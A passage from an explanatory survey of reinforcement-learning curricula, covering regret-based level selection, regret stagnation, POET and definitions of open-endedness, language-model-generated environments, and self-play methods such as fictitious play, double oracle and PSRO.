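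Vₙᵐᵃˣ(sₜ) − [rewards over the next n steps + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)].

The bracketed term estimates what the agent got. Vₙᵐᵃˣ is the highest value that the same kind of estimate reached within those n steps. MNA combines the results for different n, giving less weight to larger n, and averages over the attempt.

Suppose the predictions during an attempt are 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.3, and the agent fails, with a return of 0. From the first step to the end, ignoring discounting, the highest prediction exceeds the return by 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. If that prediction was right and the environment is deterministic, a return of at least 0.8 was achievable. PVL, however, scores this attempt 0.

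If the value function is too optimistic, an impossible level can also get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set MNA to zero on any level the agent hasn't solved in its recorded attempts. Like the older proxies, MNA can't select a level until the agent has solved it at least once.

They trained each method eight times. The table shows average solve rates on hand-designed tests after training on 13-by-13 mazes or 9-by-9 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. DEGen, their generator, builds each part of a level just before the agent sees it.

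| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Mazes with a key and door | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

In the key mazes, PLR with PVL did far worse than training on random levels. A score that favors levels the agent already handles well can make the few mazes that require the key even rarer in training. Switching PLR's score from PVL to MNA raised its solve rate from 3% to 84% with the same random generator.

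DEGen also depends on the new score. With PVL or MaxMC as its reward, it did no better than domain randomization and usually did worse. DEGen led overall in larger key mazes, but not consistently. On average, it solved 78% after training on 17-by-17 mazes, compared with 77% for PLR using MNA, and 80% after training on 21-by-21 mazes, compared with 43% for PLR.

In Sokoban, the ranking of the scores reversed for ACCEL, which solved 51% of the tests with MaxMC and 21% with MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and many of the solvable ones are hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that a preference for easier levels may help when hard ones are already common. ACCEL could also add or remove a box together with its marked square, which let difficulty rise gradually. No method ever solved four of the 20 test levels. The best regret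 proxy seems to depend on which levels the generator produces.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Training can also stall when the regret estimate is perfect. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows this with two T-shaped mazes. The agent walks up a corridor and turns left or right. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, but the mazes look identical until the agent has chosen. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it.

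If the agent turns left with probability q, its expected return is 2q − 1 in the first maze and 1 − 2q in the second. The best return in each is 1, so the agent's regrets are 2(1 − q) and 2q. These add up to 2, so the larger one is at least 1 however long the agent trains. The agent reaches that minimum by turning left half the time.

The example can be extended with ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Even an agent that fails all of them has a regret of at most 0.9 on each. A regret-maximizing adversary therefore ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never an ordinary maze. The agent stops improving, although it could still learn to solve every ordinary maze without doing worse on the T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

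Very different agents can also be equally good under minimax regret. One agent might guess at the T-junction and solve every ordinary maze, while another also guesses there but solves no ordinary mazes. Both have a maximum regret of 1. Dennis and colleagues' guarantee of success on every solvable level doesn't apply here, because no single policy reliably solves both T-mazes.

Learnability would not fix this example. An agent that guesses at random succeeds half the time in each T-maze, so each maze has the maximum learnability of 0.25. The formula p(1 − p) doesn't distinguish inconsistent results that practice can improve from those that come from guessing.

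### Solving the game in stages

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*. It keeps the minimax regret solution and then improves the agent's behavior on the remaining levels:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary game between the agent and a regret-maximizing adversary.
2. Set aside the levels that the adversary chooses. Fix the agent's behavior after every sequence of observations and actions that could occur on them.
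3. Play the game again on the remaining levels, letting the agent change only its behavior after other sequences.
4. Repeat until some adversary has chosen every level.

In the example, the agent's random turn at the T-junction stays fixed after the first round. The second adversary can't choose T-mazes, so it picks the ordinary mazes with the highest regret, and the agent learns to solve those.

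The agent's regret on levels from earlier rounds stays the same, since its behavior there is fixed. Its worst-case regret on the remaining levels cannot rise, because it can always keep its old policy. The largest regret over all levels therefore remains as small as possible throughout.

But the agent may not reach the lowest worst-case regret possible on the remaining levels alone. If an ordinary maze starts out looking exactly like a T-maze, the agent has to follow its fixed behavior until the two look different, even if another opening would be better. The guarantees also assume a finite number of levels and an exact equilibrium in each round.

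Their algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), approximates these steps. It runs robust PLR for a set time, then starts a new buffer that rejects any level the agent can't tell apart from earlier ones. The agent keeps a single policy and learns only from the parts of an attempt that could not have happened on the earlier levels. In practice ReMiDi runs for only a few rounds, such as four. It also requires a way to determine which sequences of observations the earlier levels could produce. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their test environments, but it would be difficult in most realistic ones.

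One test of ReMiDi has 64 levers. The correct one gives a reward of +1 and the others give −1. The adversary chooses whether to show the agent which lever is correct, and hiding it multiplies the rewards by ten. An agent that guesses on a hidden level has an expected return of about −9.7, while the best possible return is 10, so its regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can't exceed 2. Robust PLR with exact regret trained almost entirely on hidden levels. Both it and ReMiDi picked the correct hidden lever about once in 64 tries, as expected from guessing. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi was always right, while the PLR agent still chose more or less at random.

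The other tests followed the same pattern. When T-mazes were available, robust PLR hardly ever trained the agent on ordinary mazes, and the agent later did poorly on them. In a walking simulation where some levels required an action the agent could not know, a four-legged robot trained with PLR scored −50 on ordinary walking, compared with 257 for one trained with ReMiDi. However, when the adversary could blindfold the agent, the PLR agent learned to solve many test mazes despite training almost entirely blindfolded.

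Beukman and colleagues designed all these environments to contain regret that no policy can remove. They acknowledge that such stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that selecting levels by inaccurate regret estimates doesn't consistently find those with the highest true regret. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

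### A learner that loses its ability to learn

Training can also stall because the learner's network deteriorates. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues studied this in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), using Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics tasks built from shapes, joints and thrusters. Small tasks have up to 7 shapes and 1 joint, while Large ones have up to 16 shapes and 6 joints. They ran each method five times, for two billion steps per run.

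On Large tasks, PVL stayed high under PLR although learnability and the solve rate were low. This resembles regret stagnation, but the researchers don't show that the regret was irreducible. They found signs of a different problem: the network's weights grew the most on Large tasks, the value function got worse at ranking situations by the return that followed, and the network's internal features became less varied. PVL relies on the value function, so a worse value function could distort the scores as well as slow learning. It is also unclear which score PLR used, because the paper's text describes its priorities as PVL while the list of settings gives MaxMC.

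To test whether a healthier learner would help, Obando-Ceron and colleagues changed the value function's training and left the rule for choosing levels alone. They compared several repairs and combined two:

- *Weight clipping* keeps each of the value function's weights within a fixed range after every update.
- *HL-Gauss* trains the value function to spread probability over 51 ranges of return instead of predicting a single number, which limits the effect of very large errors.

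The combination raised PLR's solve rates and returns on Small, Medium and Large tasks with the same number of steps. The value function ranked outcomes better, and features lost variety more slowly on Large tasks. Clipping accounted for most of the gain on Large tasks, and adding HL-Gauss didn't consistently improve on clipping alone.

With the stabilized learner, the learnability of PLR's levels stayed about the same on Small tasks, rose on Medium ones and fell late in training on Large ones, so a shift toward more learnable levels doesn't fully explain the better results. The levels had about as many shapes and joints as before. PVL was lower throughout, so PLR was applying the same replay rule to different scores.

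The repairs also helped SFL, ACCEL and domain randomization. Domain randomization doesn't adapt to the learner, so an adaptive curriculum can't be the only cause of the problem. Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't claim that PLR causes the deterioration or that growing weights cause the poor results. They tested only one reinforcement-learning algorithm, and only in Kinetix.

They also extended PLR training on Small tasks from two to five billion steps. During the extra steps, the ordinary learner's return declined while the stabilized learner's kept rising. Someone who saw only the ordinary learner's results might have concluded that the curriculum had run out of useful levels.

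## POET and the claim of endless new challenges

A curriculum can stall because the learner gets worse or because the generator runs out of new levels. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduces and tests a system that researchers at Uber AI Labs hoped could keep inventing harder and more varied problems indefinitely while training agents to solve them. POET predates PAIRED and needs far more computation than later methods, but researchers still judge claims about endless curricula against it.

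### Obstacle courses and their walkers

POET's test problem was a two-dimensional obstacle course in which a simulated two-legged robot walks from left to right over gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The robot earns reward for moving forward and gets −100 if it falls. A few numbers describe each course, such as the range of gap widths and the roughness of the ground. A course counts as solved when the robot reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

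POET pairs each course with its own agent, a small neural network. It starts with one flat course and one untrained agent, then repeats three steps:

1. *Mutation.* Courses whose agents score at least 200 can have offspring. POET makes up to 512 altered copies, for example with wider gaps, and keeps those on which the inherited agent scores between 50 and 300. It favors the copies that differ most from past and present courses. At most 20 courses are active, and the oldest make way for new ones.
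2. *Training.* Each agent practices on its own course. POET tries 512 randomly altered versions of the agent's weights and moves the weights toward the alterations that scored well, a method called an *evolution strategy*.
3. *Transfer.* POET periodically tests agents on each other's courses. If a visiting agent outscores the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

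Like regret in PAIRED, the limits of 50 and 300 help exclude courses that are too easy or too hard, but people set them by hand. Suppose an agent scores 60 on two courses. An uncrossable gap makes 60 the best possible score on the first, while a better agent could score 300 on the second. Regret is 0 on the first course and 240 on the second, yet both pass POET's filter. Fixed limits are simpler because they don't need a second agent or a regret estimate, but they suit only one reward scale. POET also doesn't look for the course on which an agent does worst, so it has no minimax guarantee.

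*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports that its regret-based method, ACCEL, solved many courses about as hard as POET's after 2.07 billion simulator steps, less than 0.5% of the number POET had used.

### What direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues checked that POET's courses were hard by running the same evolution strategy from scratch, five times on each of five courses that POET had created and solved. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged hills, 13.6 on high stumps, 24.0 on very large steps and 19.2 on a mix of gaps and stumps. The robots learned to walk up to a dangerous obstacle and stand still until time ran out, because this avoided the penalty for falling.

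A gradual curriculum did better, but only on the easier targets. It began on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings toward those of a target course each time the agent scored 200. The researchers graded targets by how many of three conditions they met: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4, a maximum gap width of at least 6.0, and roughness of at least 4.5. The corresponding values in the standard hard version of the task are 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0. Agents trained with the curriculum often solved targets that met one condition, but fell well short on those that met two or three.

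The curriculum got as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors. This count leaves out the steps POET spent on other branches, even though those branches supplied many of the agents it tried to transfer. The targets were also courses that POET had already solved. The experiment therefore shows that POET can solve courses that a direct curriculum fails to solve, but not that it can solve a course chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee this.

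Transfer made a large difference. In one run, POET took a robot that shuffled over flat ground on its knees and copied it to a course with small stumps. There it learned to stand up and jump, and POET copied it back to the flat course. With the new gait, its score on flat ground reached 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling robot after the same amount of training. In three runs without transfer, POET solved no courses that met all three conditions.

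### Measuring novelty by how agents rank

The original POET measured novelty by comparing settings such as gap width, so every new kind of environment would have needed its own measure. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with a measure that needs only the agents' scores. The program runs all current and archived agents on a course, clips very low and very high scores, and converts the scores to ranks scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. A course is novel if its list of ranks is far, on average, from those of its five nearest neighbors.

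Suppose three agents have ranks of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on a flat course. If a course with stumps reverses their order, its distance from the flat course is √2, or about 1.4. A rougher course that lowers every score but keeps the order is at distance 0 from the flat one. Greater difficulty therefore doesn't count as novelty unless it changes the agents' ranking. On the original courses, this general measure led to the same variety and difficulty as the hand-made one, but took about 82% more training steps.

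Enhanced POET also made transfer stricter, because chance variation in the scores had let some visitors replace better residents. A visitor had to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a training step. This cut the number of training steps by about 20%. Enhanced POET also generated each landscape with a small neural network that computed the height of the ground at each horizontal position. Mutations could add nodes and connections to this network, so in principle it could produce any landscape.

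Wang and colleagues measured progress by the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved* (ANNECS). A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the agents produced so far, and the system eventually solves it. Over runs of 60,000 iterations, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000. Enhanced POET's count kept rising almost linearly, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Direct training and a gradual curriculum again solved early courses but did much worse on later ones.

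Wang and colleagues attributed the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to solve. They still expected the count to flatten eventually, since a walking robot can cross only a limited range of terrain. A network that can generate any landscape doesn't remove this limit.

### Novel and learnable

"Open-ended" had many loose definitions until Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a formal one. A system produces a sequence of *artifacts*, such as obstacle courses, designs or game strategies, and an observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

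- *Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, some later artifact T′ has a higher expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- *Learnability:* seeing more of the history always helps, so E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition once the observer has learned the statistics of the static. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated random channels, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because past channels don't help predict the next. POET's courses are both novel and learnable for a while, because mutations produce surprising courses but each course resembles its ancestors.

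Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They define superhuman intelligence as the ability to do a wide range of tasks better than any human can, so a system that has it must find solutions that are new to people. People must also be able to learn from those solutions if the system is to be useful and safe. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't keep surprising an observer who has learned to predict that data. It would be very hard to collect, in advance, a dataset that teaches a model how to invent, partly because people seldom record how ideas develop. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the system will have to produce and test new knowledge for itself.

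The argument is strong for AI that can discover things, but weaker for discovery without end. A system could outperform people at every task they now do and still reach a limit. The learnability condition is based on what would make the system useful and safe, so a system could also be superhuman without meeting it. The claim about fixed datasets assumes an observer who can model all the training data, which no person can do. Hughes and colleagues accept that a model with broad enough knowledge may look open-ended to people, whose memories are limited.

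They also distinguish infinite open-endedness from the finite kind, which lasts only up to some time horizon. Their example of the finite kind is AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants. The novelty of its abilities began to plateau after about a month of training, because both the tasks and the agent's network were too limited.

### When the space runs out

The main objection to POET's promise is that a fixed set of parameters eventually runs out of levels that teach the agent anything new, even if it can still generate more levels. Hughes and colleagues accept this objection and expect POET to plateau once its agents can solve every possible terrain.

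In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that novelty and learnability don't show that an agent is getting better at anything. They study *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and uses the rewards it receives to learn which actions are better. They define the *bit-equivalent* of a reward level as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach that level on average. They call a bandit open-ended if some agent can keep increasing the bit-equivalent of its reward at a steady rate.

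If there are finitely many actions, the bit-equivalent can't exceed the information needed to name one of them. For 1,000 actions, this is about 10 bits, however long the agent learns. If there are infinitely many actions but their payoffs are unrelated, the bit-equivalent grows at most as fast as the logarithm of time.

Zhu and Van Roy also construct an open-ended bandit problem. It has infinitely many switches, each with an unknown value, and the reward is the sum of the values of the switches the agent turns on, plus noise. Most switches lower the reward, but there is always another good one to find, and turning it on adds to the reward from those already found. The problem stays open-ended even if the reward has an upper limit. Bandits are far simpler than obstacle courses, but the result suggests that an endless curriculum needs both an endless supply of levels and skills that build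 on one another.

### Environments written as code

One reply to the objection is to let the generator write programs instead of choosing parameters. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used language models to propose tasks and write each task's world, rewards and test of success in Python. Python can express any computation, so in principle such a generator could create any environment a computer can simulate. In practice, OMNI-EPIC wrote code for a single physics simulator, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits what it can create.

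Language models may also explore only part of what the code allows. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) examined 15 long conversations between language models and found that the models expressed a narrowing range of meanings even as they kept producing new wording. Human discussions on matched topics were more varied. This finding may not apply to generated environments, since the study examined conversations and an archive of past tasks can help a generator avoid repetition. When Faldor and colleagues removed OMNI-EPIC's archive, the system generated much less varied tasks.

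Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, used generated code to train one agent for a specific game. Craftax is a survival game with a new map each time, in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters on deeper and deeper floors. Their system, DiCode, adds levels in four steps:

1. It picks a parent level that the agent solves at least half the time and whose existing offspring it all solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, it favors levels with high learnability, p(1 − p).
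2. A language model gets the parent's description and the agent's success rates, and describes a new level.
3. The model turns the description into Python code, which can change the map, the agent's starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal.
4. The agent briefly plays the level, and DiCode discards code that crashes.

The agent spends 20% of its training on the ordinary game and the rest on new and stored levels. Reaching a level's goal earns a bonus worth at least twice the agent's recent return in the ordinary game. Without this bonus, the agent tended to collect easy rewards and ignore the goal, which made the level look too hard.

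After two billion steps, DiCode agents had an average return of 48.55 on 1,024 unseen maps, 17% above the best alternative's 41.59. They made iron armor in 47% of attempts, compared with 15% for the best alternative. They also defeated two late-game enemies, the gnome warrior and the gnome archer, in 15% and 11% of attempts, while agents trained with other methods never defeated either.

That best alternative was ordinary training with no curriculum. The other curriculum methods could only choose between random maps, so part of DiCode's advantage may come from having more of the game to change. Mitsides and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the system:

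| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode, with a 235-billion-parameter language model | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| 80-billion-parameter language model | 45.88 |
| 30-billion-parameter language model | 44.38 |
| Language model chooses only the goals | 42.82 |
| Language model gets no parent level or results from the agent | 41.12 |

Most of the gain disappeared when the model couldn't change the starting conditions or the rules, and all of it disappeared when the model had no information about the agent's performance. Code alone therefore didn't produce a useful curriculum. Choosing parents at random lowered the average only slightly, but it reduced the success rate against the two gnomes to below 1%.

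DiCode raises the limit on new challenges but doesn't remove it. Its language model can rearrange Craftax and adjust its rules, but it can't invent mechanics that the game's fixed engine doesn't support. Because DiCode relies on learnability, levels that depend on luck can still take up training time.

### How long "endless" has lasted

The longest runs are short compared with the word "endless", and they don't all measure the same thing.

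| System | Length of run | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Original POET, in the 2020 comparison | 60,000 iterations | Count of new solved courses levelled off after about 20,000 |
| Enhanced POET | 60,000 iterations, about 12 days on 750 processor cores | Count still rising, slightly more slowly after 30,000 |
| AdA | About a month before the plateau | Novelty of its abilities began to level off |
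| OMNI-EPIC, without training agents | 200 iterations | Tasks kept spreading into new areas, but the run assumed that agents could learn them all |
| OMNI-EPIC, with training | Five short runs; in one, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6 | Count of new, interesting and solved tasks still rising |
| DiCode | Two billion game steps | Average success on training levels stayed near 50% |

OMNI-EPIC's count also depends on a language model's judgment of which tasks are interesting and on generated code that checks whether the agent succeeded. The code's results matched the judgments of 50 study participants 72.7% of the time. Faldor and colleagues say only that progress continued for as long as they could afford to run the system.

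More recent proposals would let a system change its own rules for generating problems and improving agents. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an emerging stage of research. Its definition of open-endedness requires capability to grow without limit, which no finite experiment can confirm.

A rising count of solved environments is also little evidence of robustness. POET and OMNI-EPIC train a specialist for each environment, so the count can grow without any single agent becoming harder to beat. A rising count doesn't guarantee further growth either. The original POET experiments in 2019 ran for 25,200 iterations, only a little past the point where POET's count levelled off in the later comparison.

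## Self-play: equilibrium, cycles and populations of opponents

Self-play in two-player games seems to promise what POET's count of solved courses can't show: an agent that no opponent can easily beat. The usual argument has three steps:

1. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does.
2. Idealized self-play converges to an equilibrium.
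3. Enough self-play therefore produces an agent with no weakness that an opponent can exploit.

The first step follows from the minimax theorem. The second holds for some training procedures but not for the simplest one, and even a procedure that converges can take far too long.

### Best responses and exploitability

A *best response* to a strategy is the strategy that earns the most against it. *Exploitability* is how much a best response gains compared with equilibrium play. Write u(a, b) for the average payoff to strategy a against strategy b. If the game treats both players alike, equilibrium play earns 0, and

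exploitability of π = max over π′ of u(π′, π).

In rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 because paper beats it every time. Playing rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because paper wins 50% of the rounds and loses 25%. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

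Researchers can't compute an exact best response in large games, so they freeze the agent and train a new opponent, an *exploiter*, to beat it. The exploiter's gain is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better exploiter might gain more.

An unexploitable agent doesn't necessarily win much. Random play in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent that uses the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, it won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand against weak opponents. A similar agent trained only against strong earlier versions of itself won about 0.5. The new agent did no worse than the other against equilibrium players, so an agent can, at little risk, win some of the money that an equilibrium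 player would miss.

### Chasing the latest opponent

The simplest form of self-play trains each new agent to beat the previous one. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first agent plays rock, the next plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each agent beats its predecessor, but all of them have an exploitability of 1, and more training doesn't reduce it.

In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each move is instead the best reply to the average of all past play. If the first move is rock and the player switches to a new move whenever two are equally good, the sequence begins rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper. These ten moves contain four rocks, three papers and three scissors. The best reply to that mixture is paper, which gains 4/10 − 3/10 = 0.1. After t moves the average has an exploitability of 1/t, so it approaches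 one third each. With a different rule for ties, the runs of the same move get longer and the average converges more slowly.

Only the average strategy becomes robust, while the latest strategy is always a single move (rock, paper or scissors) and so still has an exploitability of 1. A developer who trains this way and releases only the newest network loses the guarantee of robustness. Keeping it requires choosing among the saved networks at random or training another network to imitate their average behavior.

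### Games of skill and games of cycles

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that simple self-play implicitly assumes that an agent which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a *transitive* game, where each agent has a rating f and agent v's payoff against agent w is the difference in their ratings, f(v) − f(w). In a *cyclic* game, every agent's payoff averages zero over all opponents, so each gain against one opponent comes with a loss against another. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

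Suppose A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.6, and A and C tie. The average payoffs, counting a tie with oneself, are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. Used as ratings, these averages predict that A beats B by 0.2, B beats C by 0.2, and A beats C by 0.4. Subtracting these predictions from the actual payoffs leaves a pure cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.4. The ratings alone would put A first but would not show that it only ties with C.

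Self-play has an advantage when the game is mostly transitive. Under the Elo system, which chess uses, the chance p of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings. The slope of this function is proportional to p(1 − p), the same expression as learnability. Against an equal opponent, p(1 − p) is 0.25. Against an opponent 800 points weaker, p is about 0.99 and the slope is about 25 times smaller, so improving hardly changes the learner's chance of winning. Balduzzi and colleagues make this point about weak fixed opponents. Self-play avoids the problem because the opponent improves along with the learner.

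### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest that the amount of cycling in the games people actually play depends on skill. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that level. There are many ways to be mediocre but few ways to play extremely badly or extremely well, so the top is widest in the middle.

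They prove that the middle can be very wide. Suppose each player can send the other n bits through its moves while either player can still win. Then 2ⁿ strategies can each identify themselves by a number encoded in their opening moves, look up the intended winner in a prearranged table, and play to produce that result. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, it can contain a cycle of length 2ⁿ. In tic-tac-toe n is 5.58, which allows 47 such strategies. In Go n is at least 1,000, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

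No human would play these strategies, and their existence does not show that the shape narrows at the top. The evidence for the narrowing is empirical. Czarnecki and colleagues found the shape in samples of strategies from nine games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in records of human chess, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), where cycling was greatest at middle ratings. But samples can miss strategies that nobody has tried, and later attacks on the Go program KataGo showed that a cycle can include a very strong player.

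If a game's strategies form layers, the size of those layers gives a rule for how many opponents to keep. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces one with a new strategy that beats them all. In a rock-paper-scissors layer, training that keeps only one strategy can cycle forever. If it keeps all three, only a strategy from a higher layer can beat the whole population. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this procedure converges if the population is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies. Cycles near the top are thought to be small, so a population that starts with strong strategies can be smaller.

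In the human chess data, a population of 50 was enough, because the groups of similarly strong strategies that the equilibrium mixes together rarely had many more than 50 members. This number probably doesn't carry over to neural networks, which can play in ways no human does.

### Double oracle and PSRO

The *double oracle* algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, builds up a population without a fixed limit. Each player starts with one strategy, and then:

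1. The algorithm computes an equilibrium of the small game in which players may use only the strategies found so far.
2. For each player, it finds a best response, among all strategies in the full game, to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
3. It adds these best responses to the population and repeats, stopping when neither improves on the current equilibrium.

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The best response is paper. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no response can improve on it. The algorithm then stops with an exact equilibrium. In a large game, it may reach one after finding only a small fraction of the strategies.

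*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), from a 2017 paper by Lanctot and colleagues, adapts this to games where best responses are hard to find. Reinforcement learning trains a network as an approximate best response, and sample games between the networks fill in the payoff table. The developer also chooses how much weight to give each earlier network as a training opponent. Putting all the weight on the latest network gives simple self-play, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle.

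The choice among the three methods matters less than one might expect, because much of the benefit seems to come from keeping old agents. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the methods in a version of Colonel Blotto in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and the larger stake takes each area. Simple self-play did much worse than equal weights and equilibrium weights, which did about equally well. But when self-play kept all its past agents instead of only the last, it slightly outperformed both.

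Their own method did best. It trains each agent in the equilibrium mixture only against opponents it already beats or ties, on the grounds that training rock to handle paper would just make it more like scissors. The risk is that this produces many specialists, each with a trick that works against only one opponent.

All these methods judge a strategy only against the strategies found so far. Someone who has seen only rock and paper, for example, would conclude that paper is better. An equilibrium of the strategies found so far is safe against those strategies, but its safety against others depends on how well the next search for a best response works.

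### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, made that search a permanent part of training. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton dissertation, describes the three kinds of agent in its league:

- *Main agents* train against themselves and against past versions of every agent in the league. They are the ones the developer wants to use.
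- *Main exploiters* train only to beat the main agents.
- *League exploiters* train against all past agents, to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

An exploiter can be useful without being a good player. If it beats the main agent with a crude early attack that any prepared opponent would stop, it has still exposed a weakness. The main agent then trains against that attack, and past versions of the exploiter stay in the league so that the main agent doesn't lose the defense once the exploiter switches to another strategy.

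### How long convergence can take

Double oracle always finishes when the number of strategies is finite, since every round adds at least one new strategy, but it may have to add nearly all of them. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, show this with a game in which two players each pick a number. The player with the larger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one. In equilibrium, both players pick the highest number allowed.

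If the largest number found so far is m, the best response is m + 1, which wins 2, while any higher number wins only 1. Double oracle therefore raises its largest number by only one each round. The players enter their numbers as k binary digits, so the rules need only about k states, but there are 2ᵏ numbers. With 20 digits there are about a million, and a random start typically leaves hundreds of thousands of rounds.

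This game contains no cycles. Each new number beats every earlier one, so any record of the training would show steady improvement. But exploitability doesn't fall until the end, because an opponent who picks the next number still wins 2 points, the most anyone can win.

These results rest on different assumptions, but in each the number of rounds grows like 2ᵏ while the game's description grows only polynomially in k. "Worst case" means that whenever the algorithm has a free choice, it picks the option that delays it most. A game is *tree-shaped* if no position can arise in two different ways.

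| Game | Starting strategies | Choice between equally good options | What takes exponentially long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, full information, equilibrium mixes exponentially many strategies | Any | Any | An exact equilibrium; a rough one is quick |
| Zero-sum, hidden information | Random | None arises | Even a rough equilibrium |
| Zero-sum, full information | Random | Worst case for best responses | Even a rough equilibrium |
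| Not zero-sum, tree-shaped, hidden information | Worst case | Worst case for equilibria | Getting within about 1/k |
| Zero-sum, tree-shaped, full information | Worst case | Worst case for both | Getting within about 1/k |

The second row is the most worrying because its result requires neither unlucky tie-breaking nor a complicated equilibrium. But these games are specially built, and Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice double oracle usually reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to enumerate. For tree-shaped games, some variants of double oracle are also guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

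More recent work aims to make better use of each round. *Online double oracle* adjusts its mixture after every round of play, multiplying each strategy's weight by a factor that grows with its payoff, but resets all weights to be equal whenever it adds a strategy. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have had if present from the start. Calculating this weight takes little computation, because a strategy's total payoff over past rounds is the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average play. If two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new strategy's weight is 3, the new mixture is 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give 1/3 each.

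The upper bound on exploitability after T rounds with k strategies falls from the order of √(k ln k / T) to √(k / T), which roughly halves it for 100 strategies, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that newly added strategies don't keep taking almost all the weight. The researchers' measurements support this assumption but don't establish it in general. In matrix games, poker and the card game Goofspiel, a version that discounts the reconstructed history could reduce exploitability substantially with a suitable discount. The new bound still covers only deviations to strategies already in the population.

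### Cycling, forgetting and disengagement

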